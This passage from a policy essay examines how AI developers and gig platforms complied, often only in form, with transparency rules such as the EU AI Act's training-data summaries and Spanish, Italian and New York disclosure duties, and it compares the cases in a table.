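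The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. In the meantime the largest developers mostly ignored it. In March 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. Of the five summaries they could find, mainly from open-source developers, only Microsoft's failed their review.

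Developers then published summaries faster. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries on 7 August, days after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. The lab's preliminary count of models without a required summary also rose, from 20 to 46. Developers release new models constantly, which explains some of both increases. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had been under the same duty for months and published only once a fine was possible or close.

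The same companies' behaviour in California fits this explanation. OpenAI and Google met a vague duty there on time, without the threat of a specific penalty, because it required almost nothing of them. The European form requires information they would prefer not to reveal.

### What the European summaries leave out

AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. It had graded 64 of the 80 by December, including these:

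| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 got an A or B for usefulness, and none of those came from the developers in the lower six rows. The grades are the lab's own judgments, not legal findings, and its researchers openly favour fuller disclosure. The specific gaps they describe are more persuasive than the grades.

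As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for the domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but did not say which version. Without the version, a newspaper cannot look up which of its articles were included and knows only that they may have been.

Other summaries are noncommittal. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

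Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce good summaries, rich companies can too. The small teams' summaries show that the work is manageable, but small open-source teams usually have less to lose, because they often want others to reuse their data and fewer people sue them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A list of crawled sites could be evidence in such a case, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer a summary graded C to one graded A.

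Outsiders can at least tell when a summary may be missing, because the models are publicly named products. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove a violation, since OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. But a regulator knows which company to ask about which model, while New York's inspectors lack that information when an employer conceals its hiring software.

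### What the Commission can now demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers.

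TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed especially at developers that had not published training summaries. A company that answers with half-truths also risks a fine. The AI Office is therefore a second recipient of disclosures, with the power to ask follow-up questions that a novelist or a newspaper can't.

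In Europe the process has therefore reached the fourth step, a demand for change, at least on publishing summaries. In early December AIAL said the AI Office's investigation was still under way. Companies have produced more summaries, but there is no evidence yet that any has changed its training data. The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints, which may be more useful to rightsholders than the summaries because the Office can ask a developer which version of Common Crawl it used and expect an answer.

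## How firms complied in form only, and which rules made that harder

Few of the people and bodies that companies had to inform could insist on an answer, as Europe's AI Office can. Companies found several ways to give them little or nothing:

- Denying that the rule applies: Uber told the Amsterdam courts that its staff, not its software, closed drivers' accounts.
- Answering in generalities: OpenAI's Californian summary names publicly available data as a source without saying which data.
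- Pointing to a privacy notice: Just Eat referred Spanish couriers who asked about automated decisions to an annex of their contracts.
- Delaying until a court orders disclosure: Foundever told the union CGT nothing about its planning software until the union sued and won.
- Never setting up the agreed body: Just Eat's algorithm committee was still not working three years after the company and the unions agreed to create it.
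- Restructuring to fall outside the rule: Glovo redesigned its Spanish app so that couriers would count as self-employed.
- Meeting the measure while defeating its purpose: Uber and Lyft raised New York's utilization rate by locking idle drivers out.

### Changing the paperwork or changing the business

*Bending the Algorithm* (2025), a study of Glovo in Spain, distinguishes two kinds of minimal compliance. In symbolic compliance, a company adopts a policy for appearances and changes little else. In creative compliance, it makes real changes that satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its intent. Just Eat's annex is close to symbolic compliance, Glovo's redesign and the New York lockouts are creative compliance, and Foundever's silence was a breach.

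After the Rider Law passed, Glovo's managers considered hiring the couriers, using other companies' fleets or keeping the freelance model. They kept the freelance model but dropped pre-booked slots, let couriers set their own rates and reduced the software's supervision. Couriers then competed harder for orders, and their earnings became less stable. The changes did not persuade regulators, because Glovo still owned and controlled the software, and the company eventually gave up the model. The researcher got access through a personal connection with Glovo's general manager and interviewed mainly managers and specialists, so the study is better evidence of the company's reasoning than of couriers' experience.

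The Rider Law led Glovo to change its algorithm because couriers' employment status depended on how far the software controlled them. The works councils' right to information did not bring about the change.

Uber Eats employed its couriers through subcontractors known as fleets. *An incomplete double movement* (2025) draws on interviews with couriers, dispatchers, union officials and labour inspectors in Spain between 2022 and 2024. Uber Eats referred the unions to the fleets, but no fleet had signed an agreement with the unions by January 2024. The fleets' dispatchers said that Uber Eats' software assigned the orders and that they didn't know its criteria. A works council that asked a fleet for the rules could therefore have been told, truthfully, that the fleet didn't know them.

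### When courts accept the appearance

In *Working Law* (2016), the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman used employers' responses to civil rights legislation to explain why token compliance can last. Their responses varied at first. Those that best displayed an effort against discrimination, such as grievance procedures, then spread between organisations, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast on her earlier articles. Courts came to accept such structures as signs of compliance, even where they did little about discrimination. Employers had therefore helped to define the law they were supposed to obey, which Edelman called the endogeneity of law.

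*Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, names three conditions that encourage firms to comply in form only: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Spain's right to information meets at least the first two. Nobody has settled how detailed the "rules and instructions" must be, and the law includes no test of whether a works council can use the information. New York's pay rule leaves much less room for this, because a company either paid the minimum for a trip or did not.

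The Amsterdam cases only partly fit Edelman's account, because the courts stopped accepting Uber's human review once the drivers contested it. Courts may be less likely to accept an empty procedure if the other side knows enough to challenge it.

### Why good employers don't simply publish the facts

According to one economic theory, disclosure laws would be unnecessary because companies would disclose voluntarily. Suppose four hypothetical delivery apps pay average hourly rates of €8, €10, €12 and €14, and couriers know these figures but not which app pays which. If no app publishes its rate, couriers expect €11 from each, so the €14 app gains by publishing. Couriers then expect €10 from the other three, so the €12 app publishes too. The expected rate for the remaining two falls to €9, so the €10 app publishes, and couriers know that the last app pays €8.

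*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this process, which economists call unraveling, and the assumptions it needs. Disclosure must be free and verifiable, and the recipients must notice it, understand it and treat silence as bad news. If couriers can't verify the figures, the €8 app can also advertise €14, and the honest app gains nothing by telling the truth. If disclosure is expensive, only the best companies disclose.

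Platform companies volunteer good news when it is easy to check. Just Eat advertised that it employed its couriers, which anyone with a contract could confirm. A company doesn't get the same advantage from describing its dispatch system as fair, because couriers can't tell whether the description is true.

Under New York's hiring law, applicants could likewise learn little from a missing audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The law also doesn't require employers to do anything about a disparity that an audit finds.

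Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a company required to publish whatever it learns may choose to learn less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. Foodinho's apparent ignorance of its own app's data transfers fits this pattern.

Publishing a measure also gives companies a reason to exclude the people who lower it. Some American hospitals avoided the sickest patients after states began publishing hospital report cards, much as Uber and Lyft kept idle drivers out of the utilization rate.

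An outside audit solves these problems only if the auditor is independent. Dranove and Jin describe vehicle inspectors who could gain future business from a reputation for passing cars that should fail. New York employers choose their own bias auditors, so those auditors face a similar temptation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also don't settle whether an audit must cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. An employer could therefore get a good ratio by auditing only the part of the process that treats people most equally.

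### When a vague answer is the cheapest one

A company that cares only about money will disclose properly rather than stay silent if

$$p \times F > C$$

where *p* is the chance that an authority detects and punishes the silence, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of proper disclosure. That cost includes staff time and whatever the company loses when workers use what they learn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper disclosure costs €100,000, a vague document costs €5,000 to produce, and the penalty is €1 million. If authorities punish silence 30% of the time and vague documents 5% of the time, silence costs €300,000 on average and a vague document €55,000, including the expected penalty. Proper disclosure is cheaper than silence, but the vague document is cheaper still. Proper disclosure becomes the cheapest option only when the chance of punishment for vagueness rises above 9.5%.

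This would explain why companies that stop staying silent often disclose generalities instead of useful information. It also shows that inspections have limited effect when fines are low. At Spain's actual maximum fine of €7,500, the company in the example would save money by staying silent even if inspectors caught it every time.

Firms appear unlikely to be punished. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, collected expert reports on ten EU countries and found that most data protection authorities wait for complaints about workplaces. Bavaria had fewer than five such complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. In Spain, a labour inspector interviewed in 2022 for *An incomplete double movement* had received no complaints about algorithmic transparency and no training in handling them. "I wouldn't know what to do," the inspector said. About 18 months later,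 a second inspector said that nothing had changed.

Cost only partly explains compliance. *Bending the Algorithm* describes the cost-benefit view as an early theory that scholars later found too simple, because companies also interpret what a rule means. Companies can miscalculate, too, as Glovo did with its freelance model. Still, AI training summaries surged around the date when European fines became possible, roughly as the cost-benefit view predicts.

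### Innocent explanations

Some companies may not realise that a rule applies to them. Gaudio and Nogarede cite an OECD survey in which 69% of employers said their algorithmic systems processed no personal data about workers. That is very unlikely, because EU law defines personal data broadly. Some of them may have been hiding something, but others probably bought scheduling software without asking what it recorded.

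Subcontracting isn't always a way to avoid the law. In Poland, a 2016 regulation allowed only registered businesses to work with platforms, and intermediaries emerged in response, according to GDPoweR (2025). This arrangement still separates workers from the company that has the data, and small subcontractors can't explain software they didn't write and don't control.

Lost post probably explains some of the unanswered data requests in Spain. But Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer (2025), in *Comparative Report*, found that platform workers had trouble using their data rights in all five countries they compared. *Fulfilling data access obligations*, which draws on researchers' experience of requesting data from online platforms, lists 14 obstacles and attributes most of them to platforms' failure to comply.

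Trade secrets can be genuine, as with the exact limit in Uber's rule on cancellation fees. One way to test a secrecy claim is to check whether the company discloses the information that isn't secret. Secrecy can justify withholding that limit, but not Uber's silence about the automated part of the other two drivers' cases.

The unions entitled to the information were sometimes responsible as well. By January 2024, no Spanish union had asked for information about Uber Eats' algorithm. Union officials said Just Eat had taken no steps to set up the algorithm committee, but that they had also chosen not to pursue it because problems such as equipment and faulty payslips were more urgent.

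### The cases side by side

In the table, an independent check means that someone outside the company can compare its information with another source. The power to order a change means the power to make the company treat people differently, beyond making it disclose more. The last column gives the furthest of the five steps (delivered, understood, checked, used to demand a change, followed by a change) for which there is evidence.

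| Case | What the company discloses | Recipient | Standard format | Outcome data | Independent check | Paid expert | Notice before changes | Power to order a change | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2021 right | Rules and parameters | Workers' representatives | No | No | No | No | No fixed period | No | None shown |
| Italy, 2022 duty | Logic, parameters, accuracy | Workers, unions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | None shown |
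| Italy, inspections | Whatever inspectors demand | Privacy regulator | No | Yes | Yes | Own staff | No | Yes | 5, in part |
| Amsterdam cases | Reasons for decisions | Individual drivers | No | Own records | By the court | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Britain, pooled requests | Trip and pay records | Drivers | No | Yes | In part | No | No | No | 4 |
| Colorado | Split of each fare | Drivers, passengers, state | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No | No | 2 |
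| New York, ride-hailing | Every trip | Pay regulator, public | Yes | Yes | In part | Own staff | Lockouts only | Yes | 5 |
| China, register | Description of the algorithm | Internet regulator, public | Yes | No | No | Own staff | No | Yes | 1 |
| China, bargaining | Information needed for talks | Union federation | No | No | No | No | In some agreements | Through the state | 5 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Parameters and their importance | Workers, representatives, authorities | No | Own records, averages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early |
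| New York, hiring | Selection rates by group | Public | In part | Totals | Auditor the employer hires | No | No | No | 2 |
| EU content moderation | Reason for each restriction | Users, public | Yes | In part | In part | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| EU training data | Summary of sources | Public, AI Office | Yes | No | No | Own staff | No | Yes | 4 |
| California training data | Summary of sources | Public | No | No | No | No | No | No | 1 |

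Companies made changes in three cases, and each involved a body that could impose them. The Italian and New York regulators also had outcome data. In China, the union federation got fines for lateness abolished with very little disclosure because it had the state's support.

Regulatory power was not enough by itself. China's internet regulator also has it, and there is no sign that its algorithm register led to better treatment of riders. Outcome data gave British drivers evidence for a lawsuit, but they still need a judge to rule on their claims.

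Standard formats made missing information and contradictions easier to spot. They did less to prevent vagueness, because platforms could still file billions of removals under catch-all categories. New York's trip records were much harder to keep vague, because the regulator had asked for distances, times and pay. The companies could still adapt, and they targeted the one number in the formula that they could influence.

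No case shows what a paid expert adds. Only the EU directive requires one, and its effects are not yet visible.

### Other ways to read the table

New York's regulator combines a standard format, outcome data, its own specialists and the power to set pay, so its success can't be credited to any one of them. The best evidence for the separate value of data comes from 2024, when the regulator still had all its powers but no record of failed logins, and journalists had to expose the lockouts.

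The Italian result may also have depended on more than the regulator's powers. ETUI, the European trade unions' research institute, worked with a team led by Claudio Agosti that reverse-engineered Foodinho's app and found it tracking riders outside working hours. The institute credits cooperation between unions, technicians and the regulator.

Strong regulators may explain the success better than the design of any rule. All ten countries that Gaudio and Nogarede compared apply the GDPR, yet Italy stood out for the variety and visibility of its cases. France's regulator fined Amazon €32 million over the system that manages its warehouse workers, while a German court overturned a similar initiative by Lower Saxony's regulator. The text of the GDPR does not easily explain these differences. New York's taxi regulator also licensed the industry and had obtained drivers' earnings records before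 it wrote the pay rule. It could write a precise rule partly because it knew what to measure.

Union strength explains less of the difference in compliance. Spain's two largest unions helped negotiate the right to information but hardly used it on delivery platforms. In Germany, works councils can block some workplace technology, but only about 45% of workers have one. Earlier studies cited by Gaudio and Nogarede suggest that some councils are unable or unwilling to use their powers against intrusive software. Those powers can still help in bargaining, because an employer that needs the council's consent has a reason to negotiate. Unions seem to rely more on data protection claims where their membership is weak, using them to recruit and mobilise workers.

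The table also has only 14 cases, while six features that a rule either has or lacks can be combined in 64 ways. Most of the cases are known because somebody sued, investigated or published a study. A works council that received a clear explanation and quietly settled a dispute with management would probably be missing from the table, so the Spanish and Italian duties may have achieved more than it shows.

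The EU directive could allow a better test of at least one feature, the requirement that platforms with more than 250 workers in a country pay for an expert. Platforms just above and just below that line are probably much alike, so researchers could compare how often workers' representatives on each side obtain changes to the software. They would have to pool several countries to find enough platforms of that size, and check that none had moved couriers to subcontractors to stay below the line.
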